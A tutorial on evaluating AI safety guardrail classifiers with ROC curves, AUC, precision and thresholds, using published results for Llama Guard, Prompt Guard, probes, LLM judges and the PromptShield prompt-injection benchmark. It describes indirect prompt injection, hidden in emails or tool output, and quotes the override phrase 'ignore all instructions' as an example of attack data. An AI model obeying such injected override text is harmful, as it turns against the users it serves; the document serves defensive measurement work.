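# ROC curves, AUC and threshold choice for safety classifiers tested on outside data

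## Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

A guardrail classifier is a model that labels a user's prompt or an AI system's response as unsafe or benign, so that the operator can block it, flag it or send it for review. Some guardrails are themselves language models. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes one from Meta that takes a conversation and a list of forbidden categories as input and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". Others are far smaller, such as probes, which classify text using the internal activations of the model they guard. That model computes those activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini.

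A safety classifier usually derives its label from a number called the score, and a higher score means the input is more likely unsafe. Llama Guard's score comes from the probability of the first word of its answer, and a probe's score is its direct output. An application has to turn this score into a decision. For example, the detectors studied in *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) look for hostile instructions hidden in a model's input, and either forward the query to the model or block it. Someone therefore has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the guardrail flags an input. Kramár and colleagues also tried a design that requires choosing two thresholds, in which the probe decides alone on very high and very low scores and passes the inputs in between to a large language model.

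Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe text but also flags more safe text. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off at every threshold. Engineers first used the curve in signal detection, and doctors later adopted it for diagnostic tests. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in a single number, which guardrail developers often report first in their results.

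### Four outcomes and four rates

Suppose a guardrail scores ten messages, and a careful human has already labelled each one. (The messages and scores are invented.)

| Score | Message | True label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | Asks how to build a pipe bomb | Unsafe |
| 0.91 | Asks for a phishing email that imitates a bank | Unsafe |
| 0.84 | Asks how to kill a Python process | Benign |
| 0.77 | Asks for a script that steals saved passwords | Unsafe |
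| 0.62 | Asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix | Benign |
| 0.55 | Asks for a stabbing scene in a crime novel | Benign |
| 0.41 | Asks, as a bedtime story, how to break into a neighbour's house | Unsafe |
| 0.30 | Asks how vaccines work | Benign |
| 0.18 | Asks for a lentil soup recipe | Benign |
| 0.07 | Asks for a birthday greeting in French | Benign |

With the threshold at 0.60, the guardrail flags the top five messages and lets the rest through. Each message then falls into one of four cells. "Positive" here always means unsafe.

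| | Unsafe | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 true positives | 2 false positives |
| Not flagged | 1 false negative | 4 true negatives |

The true positive rate (TPR), also known as recall, is the share of unsafe messages that the guardrail flags, here 3 of 4, or 0.75. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign messages that it flags, here 2 of 6, or 0.33. The TPR and FPR at one threshold on one dataset form an operating point. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are unsafe, here 3 of 5, or 0.60. The base rate is the share of all messages that are unsafe, here 4 of 10, or 0.40, and does not depend on the classifier.

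People mix up FPR and precision constantly. An FPR of 0.33 does not mean that a third of the flags are wrong; in the example two flags in five are. The two rates have different denominators, and only precision's denominator mixes unsafe and benign messages together. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give a small demonstration with two sets of 20 items, one split 10 to 10 and the other with 5 positives and 15 negatives. The classifier has a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4 on both. Its precision is 0.6 on the even set and 0.33 on the uneven one. With π for the base rate, the relation is

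$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

For the ten messages, precision is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60, as before. Since benign traffic usually far outnumbers attacks, the second term in the denominator can easily be much larger than the first, which is why Jacob and colleagues want detectors with an extremely low FPR.

### Drawing the curve by hand

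An ROC curve plots TPR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis at every threshold. Tom Fawcett's introduction to ROC analysis (2006), a standard reference, gives the usual method for drawing the curve, which is to sort the inputs from highest score to lowest and classify them as positive one at a time.

With the threshold above 0.96, the guardrail flags nothing, so both rates are zero and the curve starts in the bottom left corner. At 0.96, the guardrail flags the pipe-bomb request, one of four unsafe messages, and the curve goes up by a quarter. As the threshold falls further, the guardrail flags the phishing request, which moves the curve up another quarter. It then flags the Python question, one of six benign messages, and the curve moves right by a sixth. Each remaining message moves the curve up if it is unsafe and right if it is benign.

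| Threshold | Newly flagged | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.96 | none | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 0.96 | unsafe | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.91 | unsafe | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.84 | benign | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 0.77 | unsafe | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 0.62 | benign | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.55 | benign | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.41 | unsafe | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 0.30 | benign | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
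| 0.18 | benign | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 0.07 | benign | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The curve ends in the top right corner, where the guardrail flags everything and precision equals the base rate. A perfect classifier's curve would rise straight up the left edge to a TPR of 1 before moving right. This curve falls short of that mostly because the Python question scores too high and the bedtime story too low.

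The earlier threshold of 0.60 gives the same results as the 0.62 row, because no message scores between the two. Ten messages allow only eleven distinct operating points. A real test set has thousands of messages, so the steps in its ROC curve are too small to notice.

### The area, computed twice

The AUC is the area under the staircase, which can be divided into vertical strips, one for each step to the right. There are six benign messages, so each strip is one sixth wide, and its height is the TPR at that step. From top to bottom, the benign rows of the table give heights of 0.50, 0.75, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1. These add up to 5, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.833.

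Counting pairs gives the same value as the plot. The four unsafe and six benign messages make 24 pairs with one of each. The pipe-bomb and phishing requests each outscore all six benign messages, the password script outscores five, and the bedtime story outscores only three (vaccines, soup and the greeting). The unsafe message therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, and 20/24 is 0.833.

The area and the pair count would agree for other scores too. Each strip's height is the share of unsafe messages that score higher than that strip's benign message, so adding up the strips counts, for each benign message, the unsafe messages above it. The pair count makes the same comparisons starting from the unsafe messages. AUC is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one.

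Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, made this interpretation familiar in medicine, using CT scans instead of messages. One reader rated 109 scans on a five-step scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Pairing each of the 51 abnormal scans with each of the 58 normal ones gave 2,958 pairs. A pair counted 1 if the abnormal scan had the higher rating, ½ if the ratings were equal and 0 otherwise. The total was 2,642, so the average was 0.893, which equals the area under the plotted curve when straight lines join its points. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed, so it applies unchanged to guardrails.

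The half point for ties can noticeably change the AUC. If the password script had scored 0.84, the same as the Python question, that pair would count ½ and the AUC would be 20.5/24, or 0.854. On the plot, the curve would cut diagonally across the tied step. Not every published definition includes the half point. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), a study of how safety classifiers fail when the representations beneath them change, defines AUC by counting pairs of toxic and safe texts, but its printed formula gives no credit for ties. By that formula, a classifier that gave every message the same score would have an AUC of 0 instead of 0.5. The difference is negligible with finely graded scores, but not for a guardrail that returns only a few levels, like the Azure content filter that Inan and colleagues used for comparison, which returned whole numbers from 0 to 6. Coarse scales also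 tend to lower the measured area slightly; a smooth curve fitted to Hanley and McNeil's ratings gave a larger area, 0.911.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that the AUC also equals 1 minus the average FPR when the threshold is set at the score of each unsafe message in turn. This is useful as a check. In the example, the FPRs are 0, 0, 1/6 and 1/2, which average 1/6, so the AUC is again 0.833.

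### What the figure depends on

If the scores carry no information about safety, an unsafe message is as likely to score below a benign one as above it. Half the pairs are then ranked correctly, which gives an AUC of 0.5. The ROC curve follows the diagonal because any threshold flags the same share of both classes. An AUC well below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed, usually because of a swapped label in the code.

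The pair count uses only the order of the scores, so the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. If all ten scores are halved, their order is the same and the AUC is still 0.833, but the highest score is now 0.48, so a guardrail with its threshold at 0.60 flags nothing. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), a study of guardrails left unchanged while the model under them is updated, therefore measures the TPR and FPR at the fixed threshold separately from the AUC. The AUC is also not the share of correct decisions. With the original scores, the example guardrail gets seven of the ten messages right at a threshold of 0.60 and a different number right at other thresholds, all with the same AUC.

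AUC doesn't depend on the base rate either. TPR is calculated only from unsafe messages and FPR only from benign ones, so adding more of either class doesn't change either rate, provided the new messages resemble the existing ones. If each benign message appears ten times instead of once, 200 of 240 pairs are in the right order, which is still 0.833, but precision at the 0.60 threshold drops from 3/5 to 3/23. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated sets of 10,000 scores with positives and negatives in ratios of 1:1, 1:9 and 1:99. They repeated this 1,000 times for each ratio and found that the median AUC was the same for all three.

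The proviso matters because real benign messages vary in how hard they are to classify. Richardson and colleagues got a clean comparison by drawing their negative scores from one fixed distribution. Suppose the vaccine, soup and greeting messages were replaced with three more programming questions that score 0.83, 0.82 and 0.81. The classifier would be the same, and there would still be four unsafe and six benign messages, but only 14 of the 24 pairs would be in the right order, and the AUC would be 0.58.

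Work on guardrails also often uses the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall. The area under it is called AUPRC. A common estimate averages the precision at each unsafe message. For the ten messages this gives (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.57) / 4, or 0.83, which is close to the AUC only by coincidence. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, showed that on a fixed dataset each ROC point with nonzero recall corresponds to exactly one precision-recall point. They also warned against joining distant precision-recall points with straight lines, which in one extreme example inflates the area from 0.031 to 0.50. McDermott and colleagues prove that correcting one misordered neighbouring pair raises AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more near the top. *TWGuard* (2026), which fits a guardrail to a local language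 setting, uses AUPRC because it needs no threshold. Unlike AUC, AUPRC changes with the base rate, which is also its chance level.

### Four kinds of data

We have not yet considered where the ten labelled messages came from. This matters a great deal in practice, and there are four possibilities.

Developers begin with in-house data, which they collect and label themselves and usually do not publish. They train the model on most of it and test on the rest. For Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues took prompts from an existing Anthropic dataset, generated responses with one of Meta's models, and had an in-house team label everything under Meta's list of categories. They randomly assigned three quarters of the 13,997 examples to training and one quarter to evaluation. The evaluation examples were new to the model, but their prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, and the same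 team had labelled them by the same rules.

An external benchmark is a test set that someone else made, usually public. Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on two and reported AUPRC throughout. On prompts, it scored 0.945 on its own held-out data, 0.847 on a moderation dataset from OpenAI and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a collection of real user conversations with chatbots. The held-out score was therefore a poor guide to the ToxicChat score. Some of the fall may reflect a different share of unsafe prompts, since AUPRC depends on that share. ToxicChat also seems to be hard for classifiers in general, since the two commercial moderation services in the same comparison scored even lower on it.

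Live traffic, the messages a guardrail receives once it is running, arrives without labels. An operator can count how many messages the guardrail flags but can't compute a TPR, an FPR or an AUC until somebody labels a sample, and if unsafe messages are rare, the sample has to be large to contain enough of them. Kramár and colleagues included user traffic, with personal details removed, among their benign data and took their attacks from other sources. This is a sensible way to study false alarms, but an AUC from such a mixture would compare real benign messages with attacks that may look quite unlike the ones real users send.

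An AUC can be computed on training data, a held-out slice, an external benchmark or live traffic, as long as there are labels for both classes. An AUC on the training data is nearly worthless, because the model has already seen the labels. One on live traffic would be the most useful, but it is the hardest to get. The figures that developers publish mostly come from a held-out slice or an external benchmark, and you can't tell which from the number alone. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.871 on public benchmarks for IBM's harmful-content guardrail, which was trained on a mixture of commissioned human labels, synthetic examples and open datasets. This means that an unsafe text, as labelled in those benchmarks, outscored a benign one roughly 87 times in 100.

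## Getting scores from a guardrail and drawing its curve

An ROC curve needs a score for every input, but guardrails often return something else. A guardrail based on a language model generates text, and many commercial services return a severity level or a yes or no. Whoever runs the test has to turn that output into a number, and two reasonable ways of doing this can produce different curves for the same guardrail.

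### The probability of the first token

Language models generate text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word, and at each step they compute a probability for every possible next token. Llama Guard's first word is either "safe" or "unsafe", and each is a single token, so Inan and colleagues could use the probability that the first token is "unsafe" as the score.

Some software reports a probability only for the token that the model wrote. In that case, *TWGuard* uses the token's probability as the score if the token is "unsafe", and 1 minus its probability if the token is "safe". This rule is exact when the probabilities of the two labels add up to 1. When other tokens have some of the probability, the rule can rank two messages in the wrong order. Suppose one message gives "unsafe" 0.45 and "safe" 0.40, a second message gives the reverse, and other tokens have the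 remaining 0.15 each time. The first message scores 0.45 and the second scores 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, although "unsafe" was more probable for the first.

Reading both probabilities avoids this. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, end the prompt with the opening of a structured answer, so that the next token should be a label, and divide the probability of "unsafe" by the sum of the two:

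$$s = \frac{p_{\text{unsafe}}}{p_{\text{unsafe}} + p_{\text{safe}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}})}}$$

Here z is the logit, the raw value that the model computes for a token before converting it to a probability. In their tests the two probabilities typically summed to nearly 1 anyway. The right-hand side shows that s rises whenever the difference between the logits rises. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) notes that strictly increasing transformations leave the curve unchanged, so the difference between the logits gives the same curve as s. It is often better to save the difference, because rounding can easily make very confident values of s identical.

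### Several scores for one input

Moderation services often return a separate score for each kind of harm. When Inan and colleagues tested OpenAI's, it returned eleven scores, including ones for hate, self-harm and violence. To get a single score, they took the highest. An unsafe input then counts as caught if any category reaches the threshold, even the wrong one, so a bomb recipe that the service flags as hate speech is still a true positive.

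Taking the maximum category score gives each benign input more chances to score high. If each of eleven categories flags 1% of benign inputs at some threshold, together they flag between 1% and 11%, or 10.5% if their mistakes are independent. The TPR goes up too, so the curve may improve or get worse. It tends to get worse when one category gives harmless text high scores, because those scores then fill the top of the ranking.

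Drawing a curve for a single category also requires deciding how to treat texts that are unsafe for some other reason. For Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues counted these texts as negatives. For the commercial services, when the test data followed someone else's categories, they dropped these texts and kept only benign texts as negatives. This gave the commercial services an easier test, and Inan and colleagues warn that it can remove the hard cases and make results look optimistic.

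A long document or email thread can exceed the token limit used in training, which was 4,096 for Inan and colleagues and 2,048 for *TWGuard*. A common solution is to split the input into chunks, score each one and keep the highest score. This can find an attack anywhere in the document, whereas cutting off the end might miss it and averaging the scores would dilute it. But the FPR then depends on length. A guardrail that flags 0.5% of benign chunks will flag about 9.5% of benign documents that are 20 chunks long, if the errors are independent. Testing on one-line prompts would not reveal this. The AUC can also be too high if the unsafe examples in a test set are longer than the benign ones, since length alone raises the maximum.

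### Severity levels

Several commercial guardrails return a level on a short scale. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, mapped these levels to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. Microsoft's Azure service had eight levels, Google's Model Armor four and LakeraGuard five. The even spacing is arbitrary, but the curve depends only on the order of the levels. Inan and colleagues treated Azure's levels as unusable for a ranking metric because they are not probabilities. That seems too strict, since Hanley and McNeil's radiologist used a five-step scale.

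A short scale does limit the number of operating points. Here is an invented guardrail with four levels, tested on 1,000 benign and 200 unsafe inputs.

| Level | Benign inputs | Unsafe inputs | FPR if flagging from this level up | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 90 | 0.4% | 45% |
| 2 | 26 | 50 | 3.0% | 70% |
| 1 | 170 | 40 | 20.0% | 90% |
| 0 | 800 | 20 | 100% | 100% |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.912. But an operator who wants an FPR of 1% has to choose between 0.4% and 3%, because no threshold produces the points on the line between them.

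Qwen3Guard, an open guardrail from Alibaba, rates content as safe, controversial or unsafe. *TWGuard* tested it twice, counting "controversial" as unsafe in a strict mode and as safe in a loose mode. The strict mode's FPR was about three times the loose mode's. The two results are points on the same guardrail's curve, and the operator can choose between them.

### Yes-or-no guardrails and the single-point AUC

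Other guardrails return only a verdict. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 19 guardrails using recall, FPR and F1 (a combination of precision and recall) because services such as Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail expose no score. They also argued that there is no clear evidence that the token probabilities of models like Llama Guard are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. A score of 0.9 therefore shouldn't be read as a 90% chance of harm, but ROC curves can still be used because they depend only on the order of the scores.

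A verdict gives one operating point. Standard software will still compute an "AUC" if someone enters the verdicts as scores of 0 and 1. It draws a straight line from the bottom left corner to the point and another from there to the top right corner. The area is a triangle plus a trapezium:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{FPR}\cdot\text{TPR} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{FPR})(\text{TPR}+1) = \frac{\text{TPR} + 1 - \text{FPR}}{2}$$

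The value (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2 is the average of the accuracy on unsafe inputs and the accuracy on benign ones, since 1 − FPR is the share of benign inputs that get through. *An empirical evaluation of imbalanced data strategies* (2018) defines balanced accuracy as this average. That is a better name than AUC here because the value describes one threshold, not the whole ranking.

The four-level guardrail has an AUC of 0.912 when all four levels are used. If the operator reports only whether an input reached level 2, the "AUC" is (0.70 + 1 − 0.03)/2, or 0.835. With the cut at level 1 it is 0.85, and at level 3 it is 0.723. A table that puts a yes-or-no service's 0.835 next to another guardrail's full AUC is therefore comparing different quantities. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) cites Muschelli's paper on this problem, which calls the metric "potentially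 misleading" in its title.

A common type of yes-or-no guardrail is a judge, a general-purpose language model prompted to classify an input. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tried four judge prompts with Llama-3.1-8B on 10,054 inputs. The unsafe inputs were indirect prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material such as emails or the output of a software tool. Fomin also ran a probe on the same model's activations. The last column below shows the formula applied to the published rates.

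| Classifier | TPR | FPR | Single-point "AUC" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, plain prompt | 11.0% | 1.4% | 0.548 |
| Judge, prompt names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% | 0.615 |
| Judge, prompt gives three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% | 0.713 |
| Judge, prompt sets a "security analyst" role | 93.0% | 18.9% | 0.871 |
| Probe, threshold 0.5 | 68.2% | 3.4% | 0.824 |

The security analyst prompt has the highest single-point figure, above even the probe's. Fomin considers it unfit for deployment because it flagged 91.1% of the benign emails in one dataset and 40.6% of the ordinary instructions in another. The formula gives a point of FPR the same weight as a point of TPR, which few operators would do when nearly all their traffic is benign.

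The points for the four judge prompts also don't lie on one ROC curve. Compared with the plain prompt, naming indirect injection raised the TPR and lowered the FPR, which moving a threshold can't do. Each prompt in effect makes a different classifier, so a published result for "Llama as a judge" is not very informative without the prompt.

Anyone who runs the model Fomin used as a judge can get its token probabilities, so Fomin's conclusion that a judge can't be smoothly thresholded is true only of its verdicts. Tasawong and colleagues used the same model as a judge and took scores from its label-token probabilities, which gives a full curve for each prompt. When a provider returns only text, a tester can ask the judge the same question ten times with some randomness and count the "unsafe" verdicts. This gives eleven possible scores but costs ten times as much.

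Judges also sometimes fail to give a verdict. Fomin's fifth prompt asked the model to reason first, but on adversarial inputs the output always ended before the classification, so Fomin left that prompt out. Inan and colleagues got malformed answers from an untuned Llama 2 model and set its result to zero. An operator has to decide whether an unreadable answer blocks the input or lets it through, and the test should count it the same way. Dropping these inputs would hide the failures, which may be most common on attacks.

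### Saturated scores and ties

Even a guardrail with continuous scores can put most of them very close to 0 or 1. Jacob and colleagues ran Prompt Guard, Meta's small detector for hostile prompts, at three thresholds on their benchmark:

| Threshold | Benign inputs flagged (FPR) | Attacks caught (TPR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 22.8% |
| 0.999 | 1.8% | 17.0% |
| 0.99988 | 1.0% | 12.8% |

More than 60% of the benign inputs that scored above 0.5 also scored above 0.999. The part of the curve that matters to an operator lies between 0.999 and 1. A sweep in steps of 0.01 would skip that range, so the thresholds should come from the observed scores.

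Rounding causes a similar problem. If scores are saved to three decimals, everything from 0.9995 up becomes 1.000, and no threshold gives an FPR of 1.0%. This can also happen unintentionally, because many systems run language models in 16-bit number formats. The largest value below 1 is about 0.9961 in bfloat16 and 0.9995 in float16, so neither can represent a threshold of 0.99988. On the logit scale, the three thresholds are 0, 6.9 and 9.0, which are easy to tell apart.

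Tied scores can make a target FPR impossible to reach. If 8 of 10,000 benign inputs share the highest score, any threshold that flags one of them flags all eight. The lowest FPR above zero is then 0.08%, so the only way to meet a target of 0.05% is to flag nothing. Jacob and colleagues had this problem with three detectors, including a small version of their own. No threshold below 1.0 reached an FPR of 0.05% for these detectors, so they recorded a TPR of zero, although the small version had an AUC of 0.976. To hit a target FPR, they interpolated along the ROC curve, checked the FPR that the resulting threshold gave, and searched further by bisection if it was more than 25% off. The check is necessary because interpolation can land in a gap between scores.

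Ties can also make the AUC wrong if the code adds tied inputs to the curve one at a time in file order, instead of all together. For example, if the unsafe examples come first in the file, a guardrail that gives every input the same score gets a perfect AUC of 1.

Reasoning before the verdict can cause saturation. Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a safety classifier and ran it with and without written reasoning. With reasoning, most scores fell below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those of misclassified inputs. In one example from a model without fine-tuning, the score of a harmless input rose from 0.09 to 0.99 as the reasoning went on. Reasoning improved accuracy, but it lowered the fine-tuned classifier's average TPR at an FPR of 1% from 40.0% to 13.8%. On XSTest, one of the benchmarks, the classifier with reasoning caught 97.4% of unsafe responses at a threshold of 0.5 and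 none at an FPR of 1%. Combining the scores from both modes recovered most of the benefits of each.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked worse than reading token probabilities. On several datasets, the stated confidence gave a TPR of zero at an FPR of 1%. This is probably because models tend to repeat a few round numbers, so many inputs tie, though benign inputs that score too high would have the same effect.

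### Error bars for the AUC

An AUC from a finite test set is an estimate. It is also an average over pairs, an equivalence that *Machine Learning Classifiers Do Not Improve the Prediction of Academic Risk* (2018) credits to Bamber in 1975. Each input appears in many pairs, so the sample size is the number of inputs, not the number of pairs. The ten messages scored earlier make 24 pairs, but the sample size is ten.

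The DeLong method takes this into account. For each unsafe input, it computes the share of benign inputs that score lower, and for each benign input, the share of unsafe inputs that score higher. The variance of the AUC is the variance of the first set of shares divided by the number of unsafe inputs, plus the variance of the second set divided by the number of benign inputs. For the ten messages, the unsafe shares are 1, 1, 5/6 and 1/2, and the benign shares are 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1. The two terms are 0.0139 and 0.0069, which gives a standard error of 0.144. The 95% interval is 0.833 ± 0.283, or 0.55 to 1.12. An AUC can't exceed 1, so the method's normal approximation clearly fails here, as it tends to with few examples or an AUC near 1.

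The bootstrap avoids that approximation. It draws new unsafe and benign sets of the original sizes from the test data, with replacement, and recomputes the AUC. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the AUCs form the interval. To compare two guardrails, the tester should score both on the same draws and compute the interval for the difference in AUC.

Both methods assume that the inputs are independent, but they often aren't in safety benchmarks. One part of SEA-SafeguardBench has 600 prompts in eight languages each, or 4,800 in total. If a guardrail treated all eight versions of a prompt alike, an interval based on 4,800 inputs would be too narrow by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight. The remedy is to resample the 600 original prompts and keep each one's translations with it.

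A narrow interval can also mislead because it measures only the chance variation from drawing inputs from one mixture of datasets. It doesn't measure how a probe would do on a new dataset. Fomin gives the probe an AUC of 0.912 on about 105,000 inputs, with a DeLong interval of 0.911 to 0.915. But at a threshold of 0.5, the same kind of probe was right on 99.6% of inputs in one dataset and 42.8% in another.

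### Error bars for a measured rate

A TPR or FPR at a fixed threshold is a simple proportion, and the Clopper-Pearson interval suits it well because it stays valid for very small counts. Suppose a guardrail flags one of 1,000 benign inputs, a measured FPR of 0.1%. The lower limit is the true FPR at which one or more false alarms would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the one at which one or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time:

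$$1-(1-p_{\text{low}})^{1000} = 0.025, \qquad (1-p_{\text{high}})^{1000} + 1000\,p_{\text{high}}(1-p_{\text{high}})^{999} = 0.025$$

The solutions are about 0.003% and 0.56%. On a million benign messages a day, that is about 25 to 5,600 false alarms. With no false alarms in 1,000 inputs, the upper limit is still 0.37%. The bootstrap would fail here because resampling data with no false alarms always gives a rate of zero. The Clopper-Pearson interval requires the tester to have chosen the threshold beforehand, without using the same inputs.

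*TWGuard*, for example, reports an FPR of 0.002 on a test set of 665 prompts, 20% of them unsafe. This is one false alarm among 532 benign prompts, with an interval of about 0.005% to 1.0%. The original Llama Guard model, before the fine-tuning for Taiwan, had 14 false alarms on the same prompts, with an interval of about 1.4% to 4.4%, so the improvement over that model is well supported. *TWGuard* also reports that training on the natural mix of safe and unsafe prompts, rather than a balanced mix, cut the FPR about fivefold, from 0.009 to 0.002. That is a drop from five false alarms to one. Even if the one was among the five, the other four would all come from the same model by chance one time in eight.

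## Reading the curve where false alarms are rare

Most of an ROC curve is useless to an operator whose traffic is nearly all benign. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, give the example of a fraud detector that catches 99% of fraudulent card transactions and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. If one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent, 91% of the flagged transactions are legitimate. A guardrail with the same rates and base rate would have the same problem, so its operator would want an FPR of 1% at most, and probably much less. This part of the curve contributes very little to the AUC.

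### How much of the area lies below 1%

AUC is the average TPR over all FPRs, weighted equally, so 99% of the weight falls on FPRs above 1%. Because TPR can't exceed 1, the part of the curve below an FPR of 1% adds at most 0.01 to the AUC. The part below 0.1% adds at most 0.001, which is one unit in the last digit of an AUC printed to three decimals.

An AUC does put some limits on the TPR at a given FPR. Suppose the TPR is t at an FPR of α. The curve never falls, so it lies at or below t to the left of that point and between t and 1 to the right. The area is therefore at least t(1 − α) and at most αt + (1 − α). Solving for t gives

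$$1-\frac{1-\text{AUC}}{\alpha} \;\le\; t \;\le\; \frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\alpha}$$

For an FPR of 1%, the limits are:

| AUC | Lowest possible TPR at 1% FPR | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | 0% | 90.9% |
| 0.950 | 0% | 96.0% |
| 0.990 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.995 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.998 | 80% | 100% |

A guardrail with an AUC of 0.99 could catch every attack or none at an FPR of 1%. At an FPR of 0.1%, only an AUC above 0.999 guarantees that a guardrail will catch any attacks. Real curves seldom reach these extremes, but some published ones come fairly close.

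### Prompt Guard 1 and 2

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* (2025) compares the company's first Prompt Guard with two successors, one of the same size and one much smaller. Meta tested how well each detects jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. It used a private benchmark built from datasets it had not used to train the detectors.

| Model | AUC, English | TPR at 1% FPR, English | AUC, multilingual |
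|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 0.983 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.998 | 97.5% | 0.995 |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% | 0.942 |

At an FPR of 1%, Prompt Guard 1 missed 788 of every 1,000 attacks, and Prompt Guard 2 86M missed 25. This improvement barely shows in the AUC, which was already high and rose by only 0.011.

The two figures for Prompt Guard 1 also show roughly where its curve lost area. Its AUC is 0.013 below perfect. The TPR was at most 21.2% at FPRs below 1%, so at least 0.01 × 0.788, or about 0.008, of the missing area lies there. That leaves about 0.005 for FPRs above 1%, so the curve must climb very steeply just past 1%. Even allowing for rounding, the TPR at an FPR of 3% must have been at least 72%. About one benign prompt in a hundred therefore outscored most of the attacks, and the ranking was very good apart from those prompts. A developer who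 saw only the AUC would have had little reason to look for them.

Meta credits the improvement to a new loss function, the quantity that training minimizes. It penalizes extreme values of "energy", a number computed from the model's logits, on benign training prompts. This discourages the model from fitting those prompts too closely. Meta's explanation is plausible, since the problem was unfamiliar benign prompts scoring too high. However, Meta also enlarged the training data and changed how the model splits text into tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function.

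Nobody outside Meta can rerun its private benchmark, and outside tests of Prompt Guard have given very different error rates. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports an average FPR of 40% on six benign datasets. The model card also gives no multilingual TPR. The 22M model's multilingual AUC of 0.942 is compatible with any TPR from 0% to 95% at an FPR of 1%, so an operator with mostly non-English traffic would have to measure the TPR.

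### Eleven detectors on one benchmark

Jacob and colleagues built PromptShield, a benchmark for detecting prompt injections, and trained detectors on part of it. The benign data include chat messages and application inputs, which combine a developer's instructions with a document or other material. Attacks appear only in application inputs, because people chatting directly with a model have little reason to attack themselves.

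The training and evaluation data come from different datasets. For example, the benign chats in training come mainly from a filtered collection called Ultrachat, while those in evaluation come from LMSYS, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Many of the attacks use a linking phrase such as "ignore all instructions", and the evaluation attacks use linking phrases that don't appear in training. Jacob and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples and tested on about 24,000. They also checked, as well as they could, that the evaluation data didn't overlap with the training data of Prompt Guard, ProtectAI and InjecGuard.

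Prompt Guard has separate labels for injections and jailbreaks. In manual tests, it labelled even "hello!" as an injection. After consulting its developers, Jacob and colleagues used the jailbreak score instead, which fitted their definition of an injection better.

The table gives results for five existing detectors and six versions of PromptShield, each built on a different base model.

| Detector | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | at 0.5% | at 0.1% | at 0.05% |
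|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.0% | 8.4% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.646 | 7.1% | 3.4% | 0% | 0% |
| PromptShield, Llama 8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptShield, FLAN-T5-large | 0.985 | 55.6% | 46.3% | 40.6% | 35.7% |
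| PromptShield, DeBERTa | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0% |
| PromptShield, FLAN-T5-base | 0.971 | 70.7% | 62.9% | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| PromptShield, Llama 1B | 0.960 | 67.3% | 44.5% | 30.8% | 22.3% |
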